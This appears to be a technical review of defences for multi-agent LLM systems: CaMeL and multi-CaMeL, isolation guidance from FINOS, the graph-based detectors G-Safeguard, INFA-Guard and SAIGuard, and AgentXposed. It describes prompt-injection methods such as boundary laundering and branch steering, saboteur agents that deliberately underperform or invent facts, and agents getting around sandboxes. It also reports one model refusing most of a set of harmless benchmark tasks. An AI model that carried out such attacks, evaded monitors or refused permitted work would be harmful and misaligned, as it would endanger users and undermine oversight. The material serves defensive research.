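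Policies are of little use here because a click at a given point on the screen could log the user in or delete a file, whereas sending an email has a clear meaning that a policy can refer to. Foerster and colleagues instead compared the screen with the page's underlying structure and asked a second model to confirm what the first had seen. These checks are a form of detection, which the system was designed to do without. Attacks got past both, and broader checks raised too many false alarms.

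In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested branch steering attacks on 101 tasks. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against ordinary agents and 89.5% against a plain two-model design, so separating the models gave almost no protection. Their system, COBRA, sets limits in advance on the values and destinations that each branch may use. It reduced the success rate to 0%, with 97% utility on harmless tasks. The same team made both the benchmark and the defence, so other researchers should try to break COBRA before anyone relies on that result.

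### Secure agents can form an insecure group

CaMeL protects one agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether a group of agents is safe if every member uses it. They studied systems in which an orchestrator agent takes the user's request and assigns parts of the job to other agents.

In the main example, the user asks the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, the orchestrator has the data summarised, and a notification agent sends the result. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator treat this instruction as untrusted data, and the attack does not change their programs.

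The orchestrator then includes the summary in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treats everything in that message, including the planted instruction, as its user's request, so its privileged model writes a program that sends the data to both Julie and the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. A monitor that looked for changes in the first two agents' behaviour would have found none, although both had passed the attack on.

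The experimenters had set no policies on what data could go where. A fixed list of approved addresses would have stopped the email. A policy that trusts any address supplied by the user might not have stopped it, because the notification agent received the attacker's address from its user.

CaMeL in each agent does stop some attacks on groups. In one known attack, public data induces a database agent to open a private database, and it failed in all five trials. But Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the gap is general. Their proof assumes that users can request any sequence of the available tools and have one tool's result passed to the next. An agent that reads outside text must then have either an agent below it or one above it:

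- If there is an agent below, some request will make the reader include the text in an instruction to that agent.
- If there is an agent above, the reader returns the text to it, and some request will make the upper agent include it in its next instruction to the reader.

Either way, an agent has received outside text as an instruction. The proof shows that such a request exists, but not how common such requests are.

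Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two separate inputs. One is for trusted instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. The other carries the data, which the receiving agent's privileged model never sees. The orchestrator would write "send the recipient the provided content" in the instruction input and put Julie's name and the summary in the data input.

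Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks for each model and defence. On average over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past CaMeL in individual agents used boundary laundering.

On OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% with CaMeL in each agent. If those rates applied to every message, an infected agent would need about 200 messages instead of three to infect another. This is only an illustration, because the benchmark measured whether agents carried out harmful tasks, not whether they passed the attack on.

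The multi-CaMeL result also depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly, and the interpreter has a known gap. If a program sets a value to A when an email contains a certain word and to B otherwise, the interpreter may label the value as trusted even though it depends on the email. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, worked on this study and both studies of computer-use agents, so much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the approach.

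### Five places where separation can fail

Boundary laundering is one example of a broader pattern that Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*. Their survey of research up to June 2026 sorts attacks by the boundary where separation first fails.

| Boundary | What should stay separate | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | The user's requests and the developer's standing orders | A user's message overrides the developer's instructions |
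| Agent and tool | A tool's output and the agent's instructions | A tool's description steers the agent to the wrong tool |
| Agent and execution | Deciding on an action and carrying it out | Code written by the agent reads credentials before any check |
| Agent and agent | One agent's contribution and another's orders | An infected agent's message passes as an instruction |
| System and environment | Outside content and commands | Text from a web page becomes a trusted instruction |

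The table has no separate row for memory, because poisoned text can enter memory across several of these boundaries and stay there after the conversation ends.

Agents have to pass content across boundaries to be useful. Jing and colleagues give each boundary a contract covering trust, authority, capabilities and stored state, and they count a crossing as a failure only when what crosses gains more of these than the contract allows. In the job-applicant attack, the planted text came from the database but remained data until it reached the notification agent. The first failure was therefore at the boundary between agents, and cleaning the database would have removed that text without fixing that boundary.

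According to Jing and colleagues, tests of hostile users and hostile outside content are fairly mature, but work on isolation between agents and on recovery of corrupted memory is less systematic. Most benchmarks test one of the five boundaries at a time, although serious attacks often cross several. A defence may lose track of untrusted text once an agent has summarised it. Jing and colleagues want future tests to check whether a record of the text's origin survives summarising, and whether a system can recover after its shared memory is compromised.

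The survey organises the research and does not measure how well isolation works. It cites Anthropic's managed agents and CaMeL as part of a trend in practice towards separating an agent's "brain" from its "hands". Software enforces the boundary in such systems, so the boundary does not depend on the model following a written instruction.

### What financial firms are told to do

Most practical advice on isolation concerns accounts, storage and networks more than an agent's internals. *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation* is a detailed example. It is a control in the AI governance framework from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance.

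Much of the isolation set up in advance applies the principle of least privilege, which means giving each account only the permissions its work requires. FINOS recommends that each type of agent have its own user account, credentials, database and encryption key. If an attacker takes over an agent that reads market news, its credentials should not give access to the customer records or the payment system.

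Least privilege limits what one compromised agent can do, but an attack that spreads can gain the permissions of each agent it compromises, as in the data theft Lee and Tiwari describe. A firm therefore also has to control which agents can communicate with each other.

FINOS recommends a matrix of permitted communications, which shows which types of agent may contact which others. Five agents that can all message each other have 20 one-way channels, but only four if they work in a fixed sequence and each messages only the next. Restricting channels in this way lowers the contact rate in the epidemic models, although an infection can still travel down the sequence.

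FINOS also advises firms to filter messages so that agents exchange only authorised types of data in authorised formats. A payment agent might accept an account number and an amount, but no free text. This prevents a message from carrying a self-copying prompt, but it could still contain a fraudulent payment. Firms can require a person's approval for unusual requests between agents with different levels of trust.

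Other parts of the control do less against infection. Agents must prove their identity to each other and encrypt their messages, which stops outsiders from forging or reading them. But an infected agent has valid credentials, so its messages pass the identity check. Lee and Tiwari's labels had the same limitation.

Separating agents by type can also leave agents of the same type exposed to each other. FINOS recommends as a general principle that each agent run in its own isolated environment, but most of its specific advice is about separating types of agent. Ten customer-service agents could then share a database and credentials, and an infection could spread among all ten without crossing a boundary. To prevent this, firms would need separate storage within each type, at further cost.

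FINOS acknowledges that isolation can slow agents down, complicate operations and hinder useful collaboration. Monitoring every exchange also becomes expensive as a system grows, so FINOS suggests using other agents as monitors. Those monitors would read text from many agents, including infected ones, so they could easily catch an infection and spread it if they could also send messages freely. Willison's rule for the quarantined model would suit them. They could read everything, but their only output would be an alarm chosen from a fixed list.

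A firm also has to check that the boundaries hold, and FINOS recommends regular penetration tests. One reason to test is the connected containers that Wu and colleagues found. Another is that OpenAI's agents got around their separate sandboxes in July 2026.

### The price of separation

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking. The table shows this alongside the share of attacks that succeeded without CaMeL.

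| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

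Claude Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly mistaking the benchmark for an attack. On the other 45, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most vulnerable without the defence, but with multi-CaMeL they completed only about a third as many tasks. GPT-5.5's task completion fell less, but none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against it even without the defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may be because the attacks were weak, since entrants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. The case for using CaMeL with the strongest models therefore depends on attacks that the benchmark did not include.

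The drop in task completion also varies with the type of task. On a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points.

Most of the failures happened because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs another can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for that case. The planner can also miss non-malicious mistakes. In several runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar case instead, and the program above it continued without catching the error.

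Tasks on a computer screen are harder still. Foerster and colleagues report that their version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. That figure represents 62 of 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the system completed 31 tasks, or 28%.

Some tasks conflict with the principle. If a user asks an agent to do whatever Julia's email requests, the instructions are in the untrusted text, and an agent that ignores them fails the task. *AgentDyn* (2026) includes such helpful instructions in its tests. Nearly all the defences it evaluated performed poorly, even those with almost perfect scores on earlier benchmarks.

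Separation limits an agent's usefulness less when the steps are known in advance and the answers are short, as in sorting invoices or checking an account balance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) fits the design to the job in this way. It examines ten applications, from simple assistants to software-engineering agents, to find restrictions that give meaningful protection and still leave the agent useful.

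Agents that discuss a problem as equals are much harder to separate. Multi-CaMeL covers only systems in which each agent takes orders from a single agent above it. Two agents reviewing each other's drafts have to read each other's prose, and a comment such as "the second paragraph is wrong, rewrite it" is both information and an instruction. To keep that kind of discussion, a defender has to leave the channel open and watch for agents that misuse it.

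## Cutting suspects out of the network: G-Safeguard, INFA-Guard and SAIGuard

When agents have to read each other's prose, a defender can still record who sends what to whom and cut off an agent whose messages look wrong. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this automatically for groups of agents that answer a question together. Two later systems try to improve on it. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also deals with agents that attackers have already persuaded. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stops suspicious messages before delivery and leaves the agents connected.

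### A multi-agent system as a graph

All three studies represent the system as a graph. Each agent is a node, and an edge (drawn as an arrow) from one node to another means that the first agent can send messages to the second. The pattern of edges is the system's topology. The researchers tested chains, trees, stars (in which one central agent connects to all the others) and random patterns.

Software stores a graph as a grid of zeros and ones called an adjacency matrix. The grid below describes an invented system of five agents. Agent 1 sends messages to agents 2 and 3, which both send messages to agent 4, and agent 4 sends messages to agent 5.

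| Sender | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a typical test, the agents discuss a multiple-choice question over several rounds. Each agent reads the question and the messages it receives, then writes an answer with its reasons. A majority vote decides the group's answer. The attack agents have instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer without revealing that somebody supplied it.

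### How G-Safeguard scores and cuts off agents

G-Safeguard works in three steps after each round:

1. A text-embedding model turns everything an agent has written so far into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each link also gets a vector, made from the messages that have passed along it.
2. A graph neural network combines each agent's vector with the vectors of the agents that send messages to it and of the links between them. With a second layer, the result also reflects the senders' own senders. A final function turns it into a probability that the agent is under attack.
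3. G-Safeguard removes the outgoing links of every agent with a high score. These agents can still receive messages, but in the next round nobody receives theirs.

To simplify the calculation, suppose each agent in the five-agent system has one number instead of a vector. The number measures how closely the agent's text resembles known attack messages, from 0 to 1. Agent 1 is an attack agent, and agent 2 has started to repeat agent 1's argument. For each agent, the detector adds half the average of its senders' numbers to its own number to get a total h. It then converts h into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−10(h − 0.8))).

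| Agent | Own text | Average of its senders | Total (h) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | no senders | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags agents 1 and 2. Agent 5's text is as odd as agent 2's, but using the graph keeps agent 5 below the threshold because it has heard only from an agent that seems sound. G-Safeguard would then remove the links from 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Agent 4 would still hear from agent 3, and agent 5 from agent 4.

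A false positive could do a lot of damage here. If the detector also flagged agent 4, agent 5 would receive no messages, even though neither agent is compromised.

A real graph neural network learns how much weight to give each number. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on recorded conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents. The researchers had placed the attack agents themselves, so they could label every agent correctly.

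### G-Safeguard's results

In these studies, the attack success rate is generally the share of agents that behave harmfully or give a wrong answer. Ordinary mistakes count too, so the rate is well above zero even before the agents exchange any messages. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for random topologies on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model | Before any messages | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
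|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 44.1% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 53.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.6% | 41.1% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8% | 76.3% | 32.2% |

For three of the five models, G-Safeguard kept the rate within two percentage points of its starting value, preventing nearly all of the spread, even though it was trained only on data from GPT-4o-mini. On school mathematics problems there was often little spread to prevent, perhaps because agents could check the arithmetic themselves.

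The results are more mixed for tool attacks, in which the attack agent extracts a hidden instruction from a tool's output and passes it on. G-Safeguard reduced the success rate from 26.2% to 3.3% for GPT-4o-mini agents in random topologies. For Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, however, the rate was higher with the defence than without it in all four topologies (29.2% compared with 20.8% in the chain, for example). Wang and colleagues do not explain this. Because the detector was not trained on this model, it may have misclassified sound agents and cut off messages that would have helped the others.

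G-Safeguard's reported accuracy in identifying attackers was above 75% in most tests of memory attacks, and above 80% in groups where agents played different roles. These figures do not show how often it cut off an uncompromised agent.

Wang and colleagues also trained the detector on groups of eight agents and applied it to larger groups without retraining. With 65 agents, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11.5%, compared with 50.8% without a defence. With 80 agents, it was 2.2%, compared with 22.8%. An operator could therefore train a detector on a small copy of a large system, at least for attacks of this type.

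### Why removing the attackers is not enough

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker has already compromised some other agents by the time G-Safeguard identifies it. Zhou and colleagues examined what compromised agents do next. Their tests count an agent as infected if it answers correctly at first but later gives the answer the attacker wanted.

If the detector in the five-agent example looks only for original attackers and cuts off agent 1, agent 2 still accepts the wrong answer and can persuade agent 4, which can then persuade agent 5.

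To measure this effect, Zhou and colleagues let attack agents act for one round, then compared groups with no defence, groups in which they treated only the attack agents, and groups in which they also treated the infected agents. After three rounds, leaving the infected agents untreated raised the attack success rate by 11% for memory attacks and 30% for tool attacks, compared with treating both. They do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. From a base of 10%, a rise of 30% could mean a rate of 40% or 13%.

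The finding fits the earlier formula for the reproduction number, R = b[dD + (1 − d)L], where d is the share of infected agents that defenders detect. A defence that looks only for attack agents detects no infected agents, so d is zero and R stays at bL, however quickly the attackers are removed.

Zhou and colleagues class G-Safeguard among the methods that look only for the initial attackers. Wang and colleagues' description fits that class less clearly, because it allows the set of attacked agents to grow from round to round. Either way, G-Safeguard gives each agent a single score and cuts the links of every agent it flags.

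### INFA-Guard's two scores and its neighbour rule

INFA-Guard uses the same kind of graph, but its network gives every agent two scores, one for being an attack agent and one for being infected. To tell the two apart, it also uses changes in each agent's messages, taking the latest vector, the difference from the previous round and the average over all rounds. An infected agent should show a sudden shift when it changes its answer after hearing an attacker, whereas an attack agent pushes the same answer from the start.

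The system also uses a rule about neighbours: an infected agent must have received the harmful content from an attack agent or another infected agent. Tracing the infection back from neighbour to neighbour must eventually lead to an attacker. During training, INFA-Guard applies a penalty when its scores break this rule:

Penalty = P × (1 − A)² × (1 − I)²

P is the agent's infection score, A is the highest attack score among its neighbours, and I is their highest infection score. If P is 0.8 and A and I are both 0.1, the penalty is 0.52, because the agent seems infected but has no neighbour that could have infected it. If A is 0.9 instead, the penalty falls to 0.006.

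INFA-Guard applies the rule again while the system is running. When an agent seems infected but has no compromised neighbour, INFA-Guard treats it as a false positive if it is more than two links from any known attacker and its infection score is not rising quickly. Otherwise, INFA-Guard assumes it has missed a compromised agent and flags the most suspicious neighbour. It also flags the most suspicious neighbour when a seemingly sound agent's infection score rises quickly. This can expose a hidden attacker early, but it could also flag a sound neighbour when a sound agent changes its mind for good reasons.

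The rule is reliable only when the graph shows where an agent's bad behaviour came from. Two agents that read the same poisoned web page can both go wrong without exchanging a message. An agent that goes wrong by accident, as in the model by Wu and colleagues at Tencent, was not corrupted by any neighbour.

### Replacing and correcting agents

INFA-Guard replaces each attack agent instead of cutting its links. The replacement is a copy of the agent with the lowest attack score among those INFA-Guard classifies as sound, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. In the five-agent example, a copy of agent 4 would take agent 1's place, and agents 2 and 3 would start to receive sound messages from it.

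Infected agents stay in the network, but a separate language model, the guard, rewrites their replies to remove harmful content. Zhou and colleagues expect these agents to recover in later rounds as correct messages become more common.

The table shows the attack success rate after three rounds for each defence, tested on groups of GPT-4o-mini agents in random topologies. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects. In the memory attacks, an attack agent's memory contains false information.

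| Test | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (CSQA) | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tool attacks | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Memory attacks | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

Another method in the same comparison, which expelled agents that seemed guilty under questioning, left the CSQA rate at 49.0%. The agents were easier to mislead on CSQA when they used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Their rate was then 79.3% without a defence, 26.3% with G-Safeguard and 13.4% with INFA-Guard.

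INFA-Guard uses GPT-4o as its guard model, which is stronger than the GPT-4o-mini agents and is instructed to give the correct answer when it rewrites a reply. G-Safeguard uses no guard model, so INFA-Guard has an advantage in this comparison that has little to do with finding infections. Some of its improvement on question-answering tests may come from a better model answering the questions. In a fairer test, the guard would be instructed to remove harmful content without solving the problem.

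The tests were also fairly small. Most of the scores for whole groups are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each test had 60 questions. On CSQA, the majority of agents reached the right answer 76.7% of the time with INFA-Guard and 68.3% with G-Safeguard, which would be 46 and 41 right answers out of 60.

Another team reran both defences for *PropGuard*, also with GPT-4o-mini agents in random topologies. On CSQA, INFA-Guard lost its advantage, with an attack success rate of 28.7% compared with 27.3% for G-Safeguard. It still did better on memory attacks (12.3% vs 18.3%) and tool attacks (17.7% vs 25.3%). The team was promoting its own system but had no obvious reason to favour G-Safeguard over INFA-Guard.

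Zhou and colleagues also applied INFA-Guard to larger groups without retraining it. With 20 agents, the attack success rate after three rounds was 9.1%, compared with 20.9% without a defence. With 50 agents, it was 9.2%, compared with 17.3%. The 9.2% was down from 10.2% after the first round, which Zhou and colleagues describe as "self-healing". A fall of one percentage point is weak evidence of recovery, but the infection did not grow.

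### Removal or replacement?

A test of whether replacing agents is better than removing them should keep the same detector and change only the response. Comparing whole systems cannot show this, because they also detect attacks differently. When Zhou and colleagues had INFA-Guard prune links instead of replacing and correcting agents, the attack success rate rose to 12.9%, and the share of tasks on which the group resisted the attack fell to 86.5%. This did more harm than any other change they made to the system.

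*PropGuard* includes a similar test, which compares its usual repair of the contaminated source with pruning.

| Attack | Attack success, repair | Attack success, pruning | Tasks defended, repair | Tasks defended, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (CSQA) | 18.3% | 22.7% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Tool | 7.3% | 10.3% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Memory | 7.7% | 11.3% | 93.3% | 85.0% |

Pruning did worse than repair in every row, though still much better than no defence. One likely reason is that pruning only removes a compromised agent's messages, while repair replaces them with sound ones that can help the group reach the right answer through discussion and majority vote.

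Replacement may work less well outside tests in which every agent answers the same question and can stand in for any other. In a software team, a copy of the documentation writer cannot do the database administrator's job, and giving the copy the administrator's permissions would create a new risk. The operator would need a clean version of the administrator itself.

INFA-Guard could spread an infection by copying the memory of an agent it has wrongly classified as uninfected. Using a copy of the memory saved before the conversation would be safer.

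### SAIGuard's alternative: stopping the message

Shi and colleagues object to isolating agents after the fact for two reasons. First, the detector can act only once harmful behaviour has appeared, when the damage may be irreversible. If an agent has already sent private data to an attacker, cutting its links does not recover the data. Second, isolation breaks up the cooperation the system exists for, especially if the suspect holds a central position.

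Zhou and colleagues' results for tool attacks illustrate the problem of delay. With INFA-Guard, 6.2% of GPT-4o-mini agents misbehaved after the first round and 2.1% after the third. This drop would not recover any data that agents had given away in the first round.

SAIGuard therefore checks a message before the receiving agent acts on it. It represents each agent by a vector made from the agent's role, memory, tools and past messages. It attaches the new message's vector to the recipient and passes the result through a graph neural network, in which each layer stands for one round of communication. This forecasts the message's influence only roughly, because it doesn't use a language model to simulate the agents' replies. Shi and colleagues used two layers, so the forecast reaches agents two links away. SAIGuard also combines all the agents' vectors into one for the whole system.

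To judge the forecast, SAIGuard uses a second network, trained to reconstruct these vectors on runs without attacks. This network should make larger errors in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, so a large error suggests something is wrong. Unlike G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard, SAIGuard needs no labelled examples of attacks.

The threshold is the median error in clean runs plus 3 × 1.4826 times the errors' median distance from that median. Suppose five clean runs give errors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The median is 1.0, the median distance from it is 0.1, and the threshold is about 1.44. SAIGuard intervenes if any agent's error or the whole system's error is above its own threshold.

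Shi and colleagues justify the system-wide check with a small experiment on six agents. After a tool attack on one agent, no individual agent's vector changed by more than 3%, but the combined vector changed by 51.78%. The combined vector may reveal an attack that looks minor in each agent. However, a percentage change can be large because the original vector was small, so the figure does not measure harm.

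SAIGuard's response depends on where a harmful message came from. It blocks messages from outside from entering the system. If somebody has altered a message between two uninfected agents, SAIGuard discards it and asks the sender to write it again. Rewriting works only while the sender is uninfected, since an infected sender would probably produce the same harmful argument again.

### SAIGuard's results

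Shi and colleagues tested groups of eight agents with three attack instances, using GPT-4o-mini by default, and averaged the results over the four topologies. Accuracy here means the share of tasks the group completed correctly while under attack.

| Attack | G-Safeguard: accuracy | G-Safeguard: attack success | SAIGuard: accuracy | SAIGuard: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 87.30% | 9.38% | 87.95% | 8.49% |
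| Tool | 66.91% | 18.09% | 88.16% | 9.62% |
| Memory | 77.77% | 39.65% | 94.26% | 3.36% |
| Altered messages | 86.11% | 2.32% | 88.96% | 0.00% |
| Average | 79.52% | 17.36% | 89.83% | 5.37% |

SAIGuard's advantage comes mainly from memory and tool attacks. On prompt injection, the two defences were almost equal.

Average accuracy was 63.78% without any defence, so isolating suspects with G-Safeguard improved the groups' work overall. SAIGuard improved it more, but it also let fewer attacks succeed, so the comparison does not show how much isolation itself reduces usefulness. Shi and colleagues did not test SAIGuard's detector with isolation as the response. The pruning tests on INFA-Guard and PropGuard are better evidence for their objection.

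SAIGuard's forecasting step also adds less than its prominence suggests. Shi and colleagues measured detection on the memory attacks with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful messages that are flagged). F1 was 98.68% for the full system and 95.95% without forecasting.

SAIGuard's precision was 98.36% and its recall was 99.01%. If three eighths of the test messages were harmful, matching the share of attacks in the groups, it wrongly stopped about 1% of harmless messages. At that rate, if only one message in 1,000 were harmful, it would stop about ten harmless messages for each harmful one it caught. Asking senders to rewrite ten messages is much less disruptive than cutting off ten agents, which may be the strongest argument for acting on messages rather than agents.

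In the tests of attacks on agents, SAIGuard also benefits from the harmful instructions arriving as prompts. It replaces the malicious prompts it detects with harmless ones, so an attack agent may lose its instructions before it acts. SAIGuard would not have this chance with a backdoor in the model's weights, because the message that triggers the backdoor could look ordinary. It handles only text, so it could miss an instruction hidden in an image.

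### Known answers, fixed attacks and older models

The same defence can perform very differently in different hands. Four teams have tested G-Safeguard against memory attacks on GPT-4o-mini agents, with these attack success rates after three rounds:

| Tested by | Topology | No defence | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Random | 14.6% | 11.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Random | 38.3% | 18.0% |
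| *PropGuard* | Random | 45.7% | 18.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | Average of four | 51.2% | 39.7% |

The choice of questions, the strength of the attack agents and the method of counting successes could all contribute to the differences. The rates without a defence vary more than threefold, so a figure from one study is weak evidence of how the defence would perform in another system.

Training data is another difficulty. G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard learn from conversations in which the researchers know who the attackers are, and INFA-Guard's labels for infected agents also require knowing the right answer. An operator could produce such labels by staging attacks on a test system, but only for attacks the operator has thought of. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest that a future version could train partly on labels that a detector generates.

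SAIGuard doesn't need labelled attacks, but it does need a record of normal work that contains no attacks. Later normal work also has to resemble that record. If a company gives its agents a new kind of task or changes the model they run on, harmless messages could start to look abnormal.

A change of model could be a serious problem. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 anomaly-detection methods on records from agents running newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents solved escape-room puzzles made from small tasks with known answers, so software could label every step as right or wrong. The anomalies were ordinary errors rather than attacks, but detecting unusual behaviour is a similar task in both cases.

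The methods depended heavily on labelled examples. Their performance also varied with the model behind the agents, and each model had its own pattern of errors. In one step that tested whether agents could ignore distracting material, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 46.2% of the time, while the other four models succeeded at least 97% of the time. A detector trained on the normal behaviour of those four could mistake DeepSeek-R1's usual errors for an infection.

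Ma and colleagues also found that errors that start a chain of further errors were among the hardest to detect. This matters most for INFA-Guard and PropGuard, which try to find the source of an infection and treat it. Between 7.7% and 30.4% of errors, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved, so a monitor that checked only the final answer would have missed them.

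The three defence studies mostly used older or smaller models than these. GPT-4o-mini is the main model in all three, although Zhou and colleagues also used Qwen3-235B and Shi and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2. Newer models might resist bad arguments better, but they might also make more persuasive attack agents. Finding out which effect is larger would require a test with equally capable attackers and defenders.

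The attack agents in these studies also followed fixed instructions and did not try to avoid detection, so the studies do not measure how much protection would remain against an attacker who did. G-Safeguard's code is public, so an attacker could train a similar detector and reword a message until its score fell below the threshold. The message would still have to persuade other agents, which may limit how much the attacker could disguise it.

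## Letting agents identify and expel one another: AgentXposed and false accusations

A saboteur that works badly or slowly on purpose can be harder to notice than an agent that keeps arguing for a wrong answer, because each of its messages can look reasonable. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentXposed, a system that tries to expose such agents. A language model rates the agents' personalities and interrogates them. The system then either steers a suspect back to its task or expels it.

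### Four kinds of hidden saboteur

Xie and colleagues modelled four kinds of attack agent:

- Suboptimal fixation: the agent keeps recommending a solution that is defensible but inferior.
- Reframing misalignment: it shifts the discussion to a related problem, so the group solves the wrong one.
- Fake injection: it presents invented facts as common knowledge.
- Execution delay: it adds so much analysis and checking that the job takes longer and costs more.

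They placed one saboteur in groups of GPT-4o-mini agents and gave each group 100 questions from each of six sets. In decentralised groups, where agents discuss a problem as equals, invented facts cut accuracy on programming tasks from 84% to 55%, and reframing cut it to 51%. Groups with a coordinator or a fixed hierarchy lost less accuracy on these tasks. Execution delay usually had little effect on accuracy, but it increased the amount of text the models processed by 15% to 83%.

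Adding sound agents did not reduce the saboteur's influence. With reframing, accuracy on programming tasks fell from 56% in groups of three to 31% in groups of six.

### Personality ratings and interrogation

AgentXposed does not have access to the agents' instructions, so it judges them by what they write. A language model rates each agent on HEXACO, a model from personality psychology with six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. AgentXposed updates the ratings as the conversation continues and flags an agent if its ratings change by an average of more than one point on a ten-point scale.

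Suppose an agent's honesty rating falls from 7 to 3, its agreeableness from 7 to 5 and its conscientiousness from 7 to 6, while its other three ratings stay the same. The average change is 1.17, so the judge flags the agent. Even a five-point fall in honesty alone would give an average change of 0.83, and the judge would not flag the agent.

The judge then questions the agent using an adaptation of the Reid technique, a police method for obtaining confessions. The judge challenges inconsistencies, presents evidence of possible deception and asks about disagreements with the group. It also plays down the seriousness of deception to encourage the agent to confess. AgentXposed adjusts the ratings again based on the answers, then uses the final ratings to decide whether to treat the agent as malicious.

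In one example, a saboteur argued that the answer to a history question was the Battle of Uhud, when the right answer was the Battle of Badr. The judge lowered the saboteur's ratings for honesty, agreeableness and conscientiousness, then asked why it disagreed with the historical consensus. The saboteur gave a conciliatory reply that avoided the counterevidence, and the judge counted this against it too. The judge was right, but an honest agent that disagreed with a misled majority might get similar ratings.

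AgentXposed can respond to a suspected agent in two ways. Guide sends the suspect messages that appear to come from the client, repeating the suspect's role and task over several turns. Kick removes the suspect from the group.

### The original results

Xie and colleagues tested detection on exam questions from MMLU. The table shows AgentXposed's recall (saboteurs caught) and precision (flags that were correct).

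| Saboteur | Recall, layered groups | Recall, decentralised groups | Precision, layered groups | Precision, decentralised groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal fixation | 77.5% | 73.8% | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| Reframing misalignment | 70.0% | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| Fake injection | 67.5% | 67.5% | 79.4% | 78.3% |
| Execution delay | 63.8% | 56.3% | 78.5% | 76.3% |

Roughly a fifth of the flagged agents were sound. AgentXposed did better against undisguised attackers, catching up to 95% of them.

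HEXACO also worked better than two other personality models, the Big Five and Myers-Briggs, which Xie and colleagues attribute to HEXACO's honesty trait. The judge has instructions to lower the honesty rating for deceptive behaviour, so the advantage may come mostly from asking about deception directly.

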